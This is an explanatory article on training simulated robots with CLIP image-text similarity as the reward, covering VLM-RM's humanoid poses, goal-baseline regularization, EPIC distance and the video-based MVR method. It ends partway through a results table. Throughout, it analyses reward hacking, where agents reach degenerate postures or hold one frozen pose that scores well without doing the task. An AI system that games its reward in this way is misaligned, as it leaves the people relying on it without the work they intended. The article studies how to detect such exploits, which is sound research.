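# Degenerate poses and behaviors in simulated agents rewarded by CLIP image–text similarity

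## How an image and a sentence become a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, a reward function turns the outcome into a number, and training makes the actions that preceded high numbers more likely. For many tasks, the hard part is writing the reward function, because nobody has a simple formula over joint angles for something like "kneeling". Since about 2022, researchers have tried to get around this by using a model that already connects pictures to language, usually CLIP. OpenAI trained CLIP's two encoders, one for images and one for text, to give matching pictures and captions similar vectors. As the *scorer*, CLIP turns a picture of the simulated scene and a sentence naming the task into a number that the agent learns to increase. Some agents trained this way do what the sentence describes, but others settle into *degenerate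 behavior*, which earns a high reward without doing the task.

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) used the simplest form of the method in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a simulated humanoid to kneel using the sentence "a humanoid robot kneeling". At each step of the simulation, they rendered a picture of the robot and used CLIP to compare it with the sentence. The closer the match, the larger the reward for that step. They wrote no rule about knees or floors and supplied no demonstrations. They call the method VLM-RM, short for vision-language model as reward model. The robot's controller never receives the sentence and learns to kneel only because pictures of kneeling score well.

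Training simulated robots to kneel with this kind of reward is relevant to safety research. In *VLM-RM*, a plain-language companion to the paper, Lindner, Tan and colleagues (2023) describe the set-up as a toy model of schemes in which one pretrained model oversees another. The first open question they list is how robust such a reward is when an agent optimizes hard against it.

### Agent, policy, return

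The learning program is the *agent*. At each step it chooses an action, which for this humanoid means 17 torques, one per joint, as the Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* documentation lists them. The *state* is everything the simulator tracks at that moment. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing: a neural network that takes in an observation and puts out probabilities over actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the *return*, which is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with later rewards counting for less:

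return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here γ, the *discount*, is a number between 0 and 1. Rocamonde and colleagues set it to 0.95 for the humanoid and used episodes of 100 steps, so a reward 20 steps away counts for about 36% as much as an immediate one. If a good pose scores c per picture, an agent that holds it from the first step collects about 19.9c, while an agent that reaches it at step 50 and then holds it collects only about 1.4c from it. The agent is therefore rewarded most for reaching a high-scoring pose quickly and holding it. This suits kneeling but not running, which is why *MVR* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores videos instead of single pictures.

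### What CLIP computes

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. One encoder turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers), and the other turns a text into a vector of the same length. The training is *contrastive*. It combines every image in a batch of N pairs with every text, and adjusts both encoders so that the vectors are similar in the N true pairs and dissimilar in the N² − N false ones. A batch of 32,768 pairs gives over a billion combinations, nearly all of them false. Most of the false captions for any image presumably describe something else, such as a dog, a kitchen or a logo, so an encoder can do this task very well without encoding whether a knee touches the floor or hovers just above it.

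"Similar" has an exact meaning here. It is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, and VLM-RM in its basic form uses that cosine, unchanged, as the reward for state s:

R(s) = (t · v) / (‖t‖ ‖v‖)

The vector t comes from the sentence and v from the picture of s. The dot product t · v multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and ‖t‖ is the length of t. The cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

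A made-up example with two-dimensional vectors shows how the reward is calculated. Suppose the sentence "a humanoid robot kneeling" has the vector (3, 4) and a picture of the robot standing has the vector (5, 0). Both vectors have length 5 and their dot product is 3 × 5 + 4 × 0 = 15, so the reward is 15/(5 × 5) = 0.60. A picture of the robot kneeling has the vector (4, 3), which gives a reward of 24/25 = 0.96. Doubling that vector to (8, 6) leaves the reward at 48/50 = 0.96, because only the vector's direction matters. Now suppose the robot crouches with its knees just off the floor, and this picture has the vector (5, 12), of length 13. The dot product is 15 + 48 = 63 and the reward is 63/65, or about 0.97, which is slightly higher than the reward for kneeling. If the learning algorithm succeeds in maximizing the reward, the robot will learn to crouch instead of kneel.

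Real vectors are much longer, and real scores fall in a narrower range. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) used CLIP to grade image captions in *CLIPScore*. The version they describe turns an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 512 numbers. They never observed a negative cosine and generally saw values between roughly zero and 0.4. A score of, say, 0.28 is therefore informative about success or failure only when compared with the scores of other pictures for the same sentence.

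### The training loop

Training repeats six operations:

1. Simulate. The current policy picks an action and the physics engine computes the next state.
2. Render. The simulator draws that state as a picture.
3. Encode. CLIP's image encoder turns the picture into a vector. The sentence's vector never changes, so the program computes it once at the start.
4. Score. The program takes the cosine of the two vectors.
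5. Store. The state, the action, the reward and the next state go into a memory, the replay buffer.
6. Update. The learning algorithm draws past steps from the buffer and shifts the policy toward actions with a higher estimated return.

For the humanoid, Rocamonde and colleagues ran this loop for 10 million steps, or 100,000 episodes, with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for continuous actions. They left CLIP's weights unchanged. They recolored the robot and its surroundings to look more realistic and fixed the camera in place, angled slightly down. They saved a copy of the policy every 128,000 steps and evaluated the copy with the highest training reward, so they used CLIP's score both to train the policy and to choose which copy to evaluate.

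The rule for ending an episode is easy to overlook. In CartPole, a toy task in which a cart balances a pole, the same researchers removed the usual rule that ends the episode when the pole falls. Under that rule, any positive reward teaches balancing regardless of the sentence, because a longer episode collects more reward. CLIP's cosine similarity is in practice always positive, so the same problem can arise in other tasks. By default, the standard Humanoid environment ends the episode when the height of the torso leaves the range from 1.0 to 2.0 meters. With that rule on, a robot could learn to stay upright from almost any sentence, and an experimenter might wrongly attribute this to CLIP's scores.

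Several groups modify the number before the agent gets it. Rocamonde and colleagues offer an optional correction, *goal-baseline regularization*, which needs a second, neutral sentence such as "a humanoid robot" and emphasizes the direction from the neutral description to the goal description. Scale all vectors to length 1, and call the neutral sentence's vector b. The reward becomes

R(s) = 1 − ½ ‖αp + (1 − α)v − t‖²

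where p is the projection of v onto the line through b and t, and α sets the strength. At α = 0 this is the plain cosine again, because ‖v − t‖² equals 2 − 2(t · v) for vectors of length 1. At α = 1 every part of the picture's vector at right angles to the line from b to t drops out. The hope is that the discarded part holds irrelevant matter such as background. Nothing guarantees that, and for this reason the researchers treat α as a setting to tune.

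In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) use the similarity to produce a binary reward. They compare the image with the goal sentence and a fixed set of other goals, convert the similarities into a probability for the goal, and give a reward of 1 if the probability passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. A reward of 1 also ends the episode, so the agent cannot keep collecting reward by holding a pose. However, a single *false positive*, a high score for a state in which the task is not complete, is enough to earn the reward and end the episode. In *FuRL*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) multiply the cosine similarity by a weight and add it to a separate reward of 1 for real success. The success reward gives the agent a second source of information, but only if the agent succeeds at least once.

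All of these are *frame-level rewards*. Each number depends on one picture, with no reference to the pictures before or after it.

### What never reaches the scorer

CLIP receives the image but none of the simulator's numerical data, which contains far more information than the image shows. For the current version of Humanoid, the Farama Foundation's documentation lists 348 numbers per step, including 22 for position, 23 for velocity, and 78 for the external forces and torques on the body parts.

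A knee on the floor and a knee two centimeters above it differ by a contact force in the simulator, but by at most a few pixels in the image. The human rater in the kneeling experiment had to make this distinction, because kneeling counted only if both knees touched the floor. The image also omits depth, so a hand on the hip and a hand some way in front of it can occupy the same pixels. Luo and colleagues point out that limbs also hide one another from any single camera. The image doesn't record velocity, so a robot that topples through a kneeling posture earns the same reward for that frame as one in a stable kneel. Each frame is also scored without reference to earlier ones, so reordering the frames of an episode doesn't change their scores.

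But the policy may have all of this information. In their first experiments, Fu and colleagues gave the policy the simulator's state, while the scorer used images. Such an agent can control its movements precisely using quantities that its reward doesn't measure.

### Three reasons for a bad result

*Ground-truth success* means that the agent did the task, as judged from simulator state or by human raters and not by the scorer. Three different problems can cause a low success rate, and the rate alone does not show which of them occurred.

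In *exploitation*, the scorer rates a wrong state higher than the right one, and the agent finds the wrong state. The crouch that scores 0.97 is a hypothetical example. The learning algorithm is working properly in such a case, and a better algorithm would reach the wrong posture sooner.

With *indistinct scores*, right and wrong states get nearly the same score, so the reward gives training almost no guidance on how to improve. Rocamonde and colleagues conjecture that this explains why their humanoid fell short on two poses, arms crossed and hands on hips, since both look much like plain standing. An agent can still score highly in a wrong posture, so on video this failure may look just like exploitation.

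In a *failed search*, the right state scores highest but the agent never reaches it. The agent may have to pass through states whose images score lower, or its body may be incapable of the pose. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that their simulated robot failed to stand on one leg because its round feet may make the pose very hard or even impossible.

Only exploitation is reward hacking in the strict sense, and a simulator allows a fairly direct test for it. The experimenter poses the robot correctly by hand and compares the score of that picture with the score of the picture in which the trained agent ended up. If the agent's picture scores clearly higher, the agent exploited the scorer. If it scores clearly lower, the search failed. A near tie points to indistinct scores. Rocamonde and colleagues did something close to this when they hand-labeled images from training as kneeling or not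 kneeling and measured how well the CLIP reward tracked the labels. A good correlation shows that kneeling pictures score higher on average, but an odd posture could still have the highest score, and training pushes the agent toward the highest score.

Without such a comparison, the cause often remains unclear. Fu and colleagues trained a robot arm to open a door, but it got stuck in a corner and never succeeded. They blame inaccurate scores, which is plausible. But a success rate of zero doesn't show whether the corner scored higher than an open door (exploitation) or only higher than everything nearby (failed search).

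Work on newer scorers makes a similar distinction with fewer categories. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) sorts failures by perceived and true success. A failure with high perceived success but low true success is reward hacking, and one that is low on both is "signal-limited". The scorers are video and reasoning models that estimate task progress, so a "high" value has a meaning that a raw CLIP cosine lacks. The signal-limited group also doesn't separate indistinct scores from failed searches. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying errors for another video scorer. Rewarding failures too much can reinforce the wrong behavior, and rewarding successes too little can weaken the learning signal.

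### The test environments

Most of the experiments use one of four environments, all running on the physics engine MuJoCo. MuJoCo Humanoid is a simple figure with a torso, two arms and two legs, whose built-in task is to walk forward as fast as possible without falling. That task's reward doesn't measure whether the figure is in a lotus position, so human raters have to judge it. *HumanoidBench* (Sferrazza, Huang and colleagues, 2024) has 27 tasks, 12 of locomotion and 15 of whole-body manipulation, mainly for a model of a commercial robot, the Unitree H1, with two dexterous hands. Meta-World has 50 manipulation tasks for a single simulated Sawyer arm, from closing a drawer to assembling parts. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) resolved incompatibilities between its versions. FetchReach is the simplest of the four. An arm has 50 steps to move its gripper to a random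 point in space, and it succeeds if the gripper gets within five centimeters, according to the Farama Foundation's *Reach* documentation.

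## Which poses a simulated humanoid learned, and which it missed

Rocamonde and colleagues tried to teach the MuJoCo humanoid eight poses, each from a single sentence. They scored its poses with ViT-bigG-14, the largest CLIP model available to the public in 2023. The humanoid learned five of the poses, succeeding in every test episode. It put its hands on its hips in 64% of episodes. It never crossed its arms or stood on one leg for long enough to count as a success.

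| Pose | Sentence | What the rater required | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kneeling | "a humanoid robot kneeling" | Both knees on the floor, in balance | 100% |
| Lotus position | "a humanoid robot seated down, meditating in the lotus position" | Seated, knees on the floor and pointing out, feet pointing in | 100% |
| Standing up | "a humanoid robot standing up" | Upright without falling | 100% |
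| Arms raised | "a humanoid robot standing up, with both arms raised" | Upright, both arms up | 100% |
| Side splits | "a humanoid robot practicing gymnastics, doing the side splits" | On the floor, legs stretched out along it | 100% |
| Hands on hips | "a humanoid robot standing up with hands on hips" | Upright, both hands at the base of the hips and not on the chest | 64% |
| Arms crossed | "a humanoid robot standing up, with its arms crossed" | Upright, arms really crossing and not just hands touching | 0% |
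| One leg | "a humanoid robot standing up on one leg" | In balance, with only one leg touching the floor | 0% |

These sentences were the first the researchers tried. They tuned the learning algorithm's settings on kneeling and reused them for the other seven poses, so tuning can't easily explain the other four perfect scores. They also tried other wordings and settings for the three poses that fell short, without much improvement.

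### How they counted a success

For each pose, the researchers trained the robot four times, with a different random seed each time. At one saved copy per 128,000 steps, a run of 10 million steps leaves about 78 copies of the policy, or more than 300 per pose. They tested only the copy with the highest CLIP reward. One of the authors watched 100 episodes of it and recorded whether the robot was in the pose for 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 of the 100 steps. An episode counted as a success if the robot was in the pose for at least half of the steps. (An appendix caption gives the rule as more than 50 steps, which would turn any episode labeled exactly 50 into a failure.)

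So a 100% success rate describes one policy, judged by one person with a stake in the result. With no failures in 100 episodes, that policy's true failure rate is probably below 3%, but Rocamonde and colleagues don't report how many of the four runs produced a policy that good. The episodes also last only 1.5 seconds, at 100 steps and the environment's default of 0.015 seconds per step, so a robot could pass by kneeling for 0.75 seconds.

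Testing the copy with the highest CLIP reward also helps reveal exploits. If one of the four kneeling runs had learned to hold a wrong posture that scored higher than kneeling, the researchers would have tested that copy and found a low success rate. For each of the five poses with 100% success, four runs of 10 million steps found no such exploit. For the other three poses, the same procedure could hide a success. A copy that crossed its arms properly would have gone untested if it scored slightly lower than one that didn't.

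### What the failed agents did

The paper does not describe the postures in the failed episodes. Its histograms show how many steps the rater accepted, but not what the robot was doing in the others. Rocamonde and colleagues' project page has a video for each pose, with only the text prompt and the success rate beside it.

Lindner and colleagues write in their plain-language companion that the robot can cross its arms or stand on one leg briefly, but not competently. The two scores of 0% therefore mean that the robot never held either pose for half an episode, though it could reach both.

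The rating rules exclude hands on the chest, hands that touch without crossing, and "kneeling in the air". The rater may have written these exclusions after seeing robots make such near misses, or as a precaution. Rocamonde and colleagues don't say which, so it would be wrong to list any of the three as observed behavior.

The researchers also don't report how CLIP would have scored a robot manually posed with its arms crossed. The failures could therefore have come from the robot exploiting the reward, from CLIP giving different poses similar scores, or from training not finding the right pose.

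### Does CLIP miss small differences in posture?

The researchers conjecture that CLIP can't distinguish crossed arms or hands on hips from plain standing. The success rates partly fit this. Raised arms change the robot's outline a lot, and the robot learned to raise them every time. Hands on hips change the outline less, and crossed arms lie mostly in front of the torso, where they hardly change it.

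But the 64% for hands on hips is too high for the strong version of the conjecture. If CLIP gave the two postures the same score, the robot would have had no reason to put its hands on its hips, and it would have had to do so by accident in most episodes. It's more likely that CLIP scores hands on hips a little higher, but by a margin too small or too irregular for reliable learning. One could check this by counting how often the robot trained only to stand up had its hands on its hips, but Rocamonde and colleagues give no such count.

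Luo, He and colleagues (2024) had more success with this pose in *Text-Aware Diffusion for Policy Learning*, where they replaced CLIP with Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. Their method, TADPoLe, adds noise to the rendered frame and bases the reward on how the model's attempt to remove the noise changes when it also receives the sentence. With this reward, a similar humanoid learned to stand with its hands on its hips, and separately with its hands above its head, though the researchers checked this only by eye. The result suggests that one frame contains enough information to distinguish the pose, and that the problem in 2023 was how CLIP encoded the frame. But their humanoid and learning algorithm also differed, and either could have made the pose easier to learn.

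A score that varies irregularly with posture could produce the same failures even if CLIP rates the right pose highest. Cachet, Dance and Sigaud (2024), in *Bridging Environments and Language with Rendering Functions and Vision-Language Models*, studied five newer CLIP-style models on a modified version of the same humanoid. They found that the score oscillates strongly as the posture changes, which can make reinforcement learning slow and unreliable. For example, when an agent starts moving its arms toward each other, its reward may drop before it rises. They also found that a small increase in score can correspond to a large change in posture, so a small gap between two scores is weak evidence that the model fails to distinguish the poses.

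Cachet and colleagues' method separates the scorer's failures from the controller's better than ordinary training does. They first search for the body position with the highest score, then give that position to a controller trained to reach arbitrary positions. If the description asks for crossed arms and the search returns a robot with uncrossed arms, the scorer is at fault. If the search returns crossed arms but the robot doesn't reach that position, the controller is at fault. But they compared methods across 256 text descriptions using the models' own scores rather than human labels of each pose, so their averages don't show which one failed for a given pose.

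### Are the round feet to blame?

The humanoid did not learn to stand on one leg. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect its body is the cause, since its round feet give it little to balance on. It still stood on two legs in every test episode, but balancing on two feet is much easier than balancing on one.

There is some independent support for a physical explanation of the humanoid's trouble standing on one leg. Cachet and colleagues say they added proper feet to the humanoid so that it could stand stably. The remark that it can stand on one leg briefly also fits. If CLIP couldn't recognize the pose, the humanoid would have little reason to lift a leg at all, so lifting one and then losing its balance suggests a physical problem.

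These results don't show that the pose is impossible. A direct test would replace CLIP with a reward computed from simulator data, given for each step in which one foot is off the floor and the torso is upright. If a robot trained on that reward also fell over, its body would be the likely cause. If it succeeded, CLIP would again be the suspected cause. The researchers don't report running this test.

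### Textures and camera

The researchers varied the colors and camera for one pose, kneeling. With the original colors and camera, the robot succeeded in 36% of episodes. With more realistic colors for the robot and background, it succeeded in 91%. When they also replaced the standard camera, which follows the robot, with their fixed one, it succeeded in 100%.

Rocamonde and colleagues conclude that the textures are critical and the camera is less so. They attribute this to realistic pictures being closer to CLIP's training images. The textures probably had an effect, since success rose 55 percentage points with them, from 36% to 91%, though 36% is far from total failure. The ranking of the two changes is less certain because the researchers didn't test the new camera with the old colors. The camera was added after the textures, when only 9 points remained to gain, and it gained all of them.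 It might have added much more on the original scene. They also don't say how many training runs each figure is based on, and a 9-point gap between single policies could come from the random seed.

What the robot did in the other 64% of episodes on the original scene is again not on record.

### Model size

The choice of CLIP model mattered even more. The researchers trained the robot to kneel with four models, using two seeds for each:

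| CLIP model | Success rate on kneeling |
|---|---|
| RN50 | 0% |
| ViT-L-14 | 0% |
| ViT-H-14 | 0% |
| ViT-bigG-14 | 100% |

The pass mark of half an episode doesn't create this jump. The rater's raw labels also differ starkly between ViT-H-14 and ViT-bigG-14.

It's harder to say that size alone caused it. RN50 is one of OpenAI's original models, while the other three come from the OpenCLIP project and were trained on a different set of images. That leaves three comparable models, only one of which succeeded. The researchers also tuned the learning algorithm on kneeling, but they don't specify which model they used. If it was the largest, the settings may have suited its rewards better than those of the smaller models.

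The project also came closest to observing exploitation with the smaller models. According to the companion piece, preliminary experiments with smaller CLIP models produced some behavior that looked like reward hacking, which disappeared entirely with larger ones. The piece doesn't describe the behavior or name the task. The project page has a video of a kneeling attempt for each of the four models, but no text linking any of them to the reported behavior. The three 0% scores may therefore include cases of exploitation, but the published material doesn't establish that they do.

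### EPIC distance: how well the score separates right from wrong

Training a robot and then watching 100 episodes is expensive, so the researchers also compared the reward functions directly. They used *EPIC distance* (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which measures how far apart two reward functions are while ignoring differences that don't affect which policy is best. For rewards R₁ and R₂ it is

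D(R₁, R₂) = √(1 − ρ(C(R₁), C(R₂))) / √2

Here ρ is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation over a chosen set of transitions, and C is a correction that removes harmless differences. To compute it, let u(x) be the average reward for a step that starts in state x, with a random action and a random next state, and let ū be the average of u over random states. For a step from s to s′, the corrected reward is

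R(s, a, s′) − u(s) + γ(u(s′) − ū)

A CLIP reward depends only on the state that the robot arrives in, so u is the same for every starting state. The part with γ is then zero, and the correction only subtracts the average reward. Subtracting a constant doesn't change a correlation, so the distance simplifies to

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

It is 0 when the two rewards rise and fall together perfectly, about 0.71 when they are unrelated, and 1 when they are exact opposites.

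For a pose, the true reward is 1 in the right posture and 0 otherwise. If q is the share of images that show the right posture, m₁ and m₀ are the average CLIP scores of right and wrong images, and σ is the standard deviation of all the scores, then

ρ = √(q(1 − q)) · (m₁ − m₀)/σ

So what EPIC distance measures here is the gap between two averages, relative to how much the scores vary.

For kneeling, Rocamonde and colleagues found that the distance fell steadily as the models grew, in close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of model size. They plot the four models on a scale marked from 0.4 to 0.6, which corresponds to correlations from about 0.68 down to 0.28. As model size increased, the success rate on the task stayed at zero and then jumped to 100%.

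A made-up example shows how a reward can have a low EPIC distance and still teach the wrong pose. Take 1,000 images, half of them of a kneeling robot. All 500 kneeling images score 0.30. Of the others, 499 score 0.26, and one, an odd crouch, scores 0.35. The correlation between score and kneeling is 0.99, and the EPIC distance is 0.07, close to the perfect value of 0. But an agent that can hold the crouch earns more from it than from kneeling, so successful training would produce a crouching robot. EPIC distance averages over all the images, so a single wrong pose barely affects it, even if that pose has the highest score and is the one the agent learns. As CLIP models improve, the average scores of kneeling and other images may separate gradually, while the highest-scoring pose changes from a wrong one to the right one all at once. This would explain the jump, although nobody has tested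 it on these models.

The example also contradicts a claim in the paper's appendix that the quality of the policy with the highest CLIP reward "depends entirely" on the correlation. In the example, the correlation is 0.99, but that policy never kneels.

Using EPIC distance to look for exploits has a second problem. The researchers took their images from a single training run, the one with the highest reward under the largest CLIP model, and one author labeled each image as kneeling or not. That run ended in real kneeling. A humanoid trained with a smaller model may have ended up in different postures, which are probably rare or missing in the labeled set. A small model's EPIC distance could therefore look acceptable even if its scores are badly wrong on the postures its humanoid would find.

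The researchers' histograms also show that scores for kneeling and non-kneeling poses separate more clearly with larger models. The histograms use only those two labels, so they don't show which wrong poses scored well.

### What goal-baseline regularization changed

The formula for *goal-baseline regularization*, the optional correction with a neutral sentence (for every humanoid pose, "a humanoid robot"), is easier to interpret after splitting the distance into two parts at right angles. With t for the goal sentence, v for the picture and p for the picture's projection onto the line through the two sentences, as before, the reward equals

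R = 1 − ½‖p − t‖² − ½(1 − α)²‖v − p‖²

The first penalty measures how far the picture is from the goal along the line from "a humanoid robot" to "a humanoid robot kneeling". The second measures how far it lies off that line. The setting α affects only the second penalty, which counts in full at α = 0, a quarter as much at α = 0.5, and not at all at α = 1. If the difference between crossed and hanging arms lies off the line, a higher α suppresses it along with the background.

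For kneeling, the correction lowered the EPIC distance for models of all four sizes, and it helped the small ones more. Most intermediate values of α did better than either 0 or 1. However, all eight success rates in the main results come from training without the correction. With the largest model, the robot already knelt in every episode, so the correction could not have improved the success rate. Training with the corrected ViT-H-14 reward would have been a more informative test, because that model scored 0% without the correction, but Rocamonde and colleagues report no such result.

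The researchers tried the correction on the three poses that fell short. At α = 0.2 the robot performed about as well as before, and at 0.4 and 0.6 it did worse. They suggest that the correction may help small models more than large ones, or that the improvement is too small to show up in behavior. A third possibility, which they don't raise, is that the discarded part of the vector contains some of the information about the arms. The decline at higher α is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

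The correction therefore improved a measure of the reward on one humanoid pose, but none of the paper's humanoid experiments show that it improved the robot's behavior.

### Two simpler tasks

Progress in CartPole can be measured by the angle of the pole alone, and progress in MountainCar by the horizontal position of a car that has to climb a hill, so the researchers could plot the CLIP reward for every angle and position. In CartPole, with the sentence "pole vertically upright on top of the cart", the reward peaked when the pole was upright, and the correction made little difference.

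In the standard version of MountainCar, a plain line drawing, the reward was highest roughly at the top of the hill but rose and fell irregularly on the way there. When the researchers drew a realistic mountain and car and applied the correction, the curve became smooth, and at high α it resembled the slope of the hill. Agents succeeded every time in CartPole and the realistic MountainCar for most values of α, but in the plain version they failed to find the reward's peak.

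The agents in these successes didn't learn from CLIP alone. When the researchers removed the rules that end an episode early, they added a penalty for dropping the pole in CartPole and a bonus for reaching the goal in MountainCar, both based on information from the simulator. The 100% figures therefore show only that CLIP's reward works in combination with some true information about success. The failure in the plain MountainCar shows that the bonus alone wasn't enough there.

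Koussios, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning*, later reused the same sentences for both tasks but removed this help, disabling early endings and giving the agent no true task reward. With an unmodified ViT-B-16, a much smaller CLIP model with 86 million parameters, training on CartPole failed to converge in an experiment with five seeds. It converged when they fine-tuned the model during training to give mirror-image pictures similar scores and upside-down ones different scores. The initial failure could be due to the small model, the missing penalty or the different learning algorithm, but it shows that an arbitrary CLIP model can't be relied on even for CartPole.

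Koussios and colleagues also compared their method with goal-baseline regularization and found that theirs did better on all four of their tasks. For this comparison, they first trained the CLIP models on the true reward until the models could partly solve each task, so the results are little evidence of how CLIP performs without that training.

### Has anyone repeated the humanoid result?

The closest thing to an independent replication, from 2024, gave mixed results. As a comparison for TADPoLe, Luo, He and colleagues trained a humanoid with the VLM-RM reward and the same ViT-bigG-14 model. They used the humanoid from the DeepMind Control Suite, another set of simulated tasks, with green grass and a blue sky. They changed the learning algorithm, shortened training to 2 million steps, and began their prompts with "a person" instead of "a humanoid robot". They evaluated the final copy of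 each policy rather than the one with the highest reward. They also used 25 paid raters instead of a single author, and accepted a pose if most of the raters thought the video matched the prompt.

The humanoid learned to stand, collecting an average true reward of 247 over five seeds, compared with 288 for humanoids trained on the true reward itself. The participants also accepted the lotus position and the splits, but they rejected kneeling, the pose the 2023 study had used for all its tests of textures, camera and model size. A simulated dog trained with the same kind of image–text reward also failed to learn to stand.

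The failure on kneeling doesn't refute the original result, because so much else was different. Two million steps may have been too few, or "a person kneeling" may describe that robot poorly. The robot may also have exploited the reward, since the researchers don't describe the posture that the participants rejected. The failure does show that using the largest model isn't sufficient on its own. The same robot learned to kneel with the TADPoLe reward and the same learning algorithm, so its body was capable of it.

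No independent group appears to have repeated the eight poses in 2025 or 2026. Koussios and colleagues deliberately left out the humanoid because success on it depends on subjective human labels. In *MVR*, Luo and colleagues used VLM-RM as a baseline for other humanoid tasks, but they ran it with ViT-H-14 to match the size of their own video model. The 2023 humanoid never learned to kneel with ViT-H-14, so a weak result for this baseline is little evidence of how the largest model would perform.

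### How robust is the reward?

Rocamonde and colleagues call such rewards "remarkably robust as long as the VLM is large enough" in their abstract. Later, they propose that future work study how well the rewards withstand optimization pressure, that is, when an agent searches hard for high scores. They raise the same issue about earlier researchers, who built a success detector but never trained an agent against it.

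There is some evidence that the reward is robust, but it is limited. Five poses succeeded in policies selected for high CLIP reward, where an exploit was most likely to appear. The companion piece reports that the researchers were somewhat surprised by how little reward hacking they found. But the condition that the CLIP model be "large enough" rests on one pose, two seeds per model and a single model above the threshold. That model also scored all three poses that fell short. The researchers attribute those shortfalls to the limits of CLIP and of the robot's body. They may be right, but a reward that is robust only for poses CLIP can distinguish is less useful if nobody knows in advance which poses those are.

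Every humanoid run also used the same optimization pressure, with the same algorithm, 10 million training steps and episodes of 100 steps. An exploit such as an unusual posture that takes precise balance might be too hard to find with that much training. Someone could test this by keeping ViT-bigG-14 fixed, training for much longer or with a stronger algorithm, and checking whether the CLIP reward keeps rising while the rater accepts fewer episodes. Until then, it is safer to follow the advice in the paper's discussion of limitations and monitor agents trained this way by some means other than the reward.

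## Why a running or walking task can end in one held pose

Rewarding an agent for holding one pose works for kneeling, but running is a movement, and a single frame can show only one moment of a stride. Some moments look more like running than others, so an agent rewarded for each frame separately can earn more by freezing in the pose that looks most like running than by actually running.

In a made-up example, a robot's stride repeats every four frames, and CLIP scores those frames 0.22, 0.26, 0.30 and 0.26 against "a humanoid robot running". The average is 0.26, so running for 1,000 steps earns 260, while holding the third pose earns 0.30 per step, or 300. Holding the pose also earns more with discounting, about 30 against 26 over a long episode at γ = 0.99. Whatever the scores, holding the best-scoring pose earns at least as much as running, because an average can't exceed the largest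 number in it. The two tie only if all the frames score the same.

Holding any pose that scores above 0.26 gets more reward than running. The pose can be one that no runner passes through, such as standing with bent knees and arms pumped up.

The argument assumes that the robot can hold the highest-scoring pose and that no other reward favors movement. The best moment of a stride may have both feet off the ground, which the robot can't hold. If the best pose it can hold scores 0.25, running earns a higher total, 260 to 250. The robot might also rock between two good frames that score 0.30 and 0.26, which earns 280. If the task also rewards forward speed, that reward can easily outweigh a difference of 0.04 per step.

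### MVR: scoring videos instead of pictures

Luo and colleagues designed MVR (multi-view video reward shaping) largely to avoid this problem. They criticize rewards based on image–text similarity for three reasons. First, these rewards favor the single best-matching state, so an agent can't learn a rhythmic movement from them. Second, the robot's limbs hide each other when seen from one camera, so the score depends partly on where the camera is. Third, most methods add the score to the task reward, and this can change which policy is best.

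MVR works as follows:

1. The agent trains as usual. The program renders one episode in nine as a video, from one of four cameras placed at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° around the robot.
2. ViCLIP, a video version of CLIP, compares 64-frame segments of the video with the task sentence.
3. A small network learns to give each simulator state a number, its *relevance* to the task. It learns from comparisons between pairs of segments.
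4. The program keeps the ten state sequences with the highest video–text scores as a reference set.
5. At every step, the agent gets the task reward plus a term that compares the relevance of its current state with that of the reference states.

The comparisons in step 3 use the logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). If two videos score ψ and ψ′, σ(ψ − ψ′) is taken as the probability that the first matches the sentence better. The network's average relevance over the two state sequences has to reproduce that probability. A second training term makes state sequences similar when their videos are similar, to reduce the effect of the camera. Luo and colleagues say that frontal views often score higher for the same behavior because more of the body is visible.

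The reward for state s is

r(s) = r_task(s) + w · E[log σ(f(s) − f(s′))]

where f is the relevance, s′ is a state from the reference set, E is the average over such states, and w is a weight. The researchers chose w separately for each task from 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

The relevance network is trained on videos, but the reward at each step still depends on one state. So if one state had the highest relevance and the robot could stay in it, staying would earn the most from the added term. The risk is smaller than with pictures because a simulator state can include velocity, so the network can give the same posture different scores at full speed and at rest.

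### Does the added term fade?

In Luo and colleagues' formula, the added term does not approach zero as the agent's behavior comes to match the reference set, although they say it does, leaving the task reward to determine what the agent learns. When the agent's state and the reference state are equally relevant, the term is log ½, or about −0.69. Relevance lies between −1 and 1, so the term ranges from −2.13 to −0.13.

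At a match, the term is −0.69 per step, but it still rises with relevance, so it can favor one policy over another. A constant couldn't do this in episodes of fixed length, since every policy would receive the same total. A small rise in relevance at a match increases the term by half as much, compared with almost 90% as much when the agent's states are far worse than the reference. The agent's incentive to look more relevant therefore weakens as it improves, but much of it remains.

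In successful episodes of a task called Sit_Hard, the researchers found that the term's average size over the last 100 steps had fallen to about 23% of its value early in training. If they computed it with the published formula, the final states must have been clearly more relevant than the reference states, because equally relevant states would have given a larger value.

### Results on nine humanoid tasks

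Luo and colleagues tested MVR on 19 tasks. Nine came from HumanoidBench, with three seeds and 10 million steps per run, and ten came from Meta-World, with five seeds and 1 million steps per run. They left out HumanoidBench's hurdle and manipulation tasks because agents made no meaningful progress on them within 10 million steps.

The experiments compared MVR with three alternatives that used the same learning algorithm, TQC. One used the task reward alone, and another added an image–text score, following the VLM-RM method. The third, RoboCLIP, scores the video of a whole episode once, at the end. The table gives average returns, out of a maximum of 1,000, and standard deviations. Its last column gives the benchmark's threshold for success.

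| Task | Task reward alone | + VLM-RM | + RoboCLIP | MVR | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Posture* | | | | | |
| Stand | 577 ± 371 | 729 ± 102 | 850 ± 109 | 919 ± 29 | 800 |
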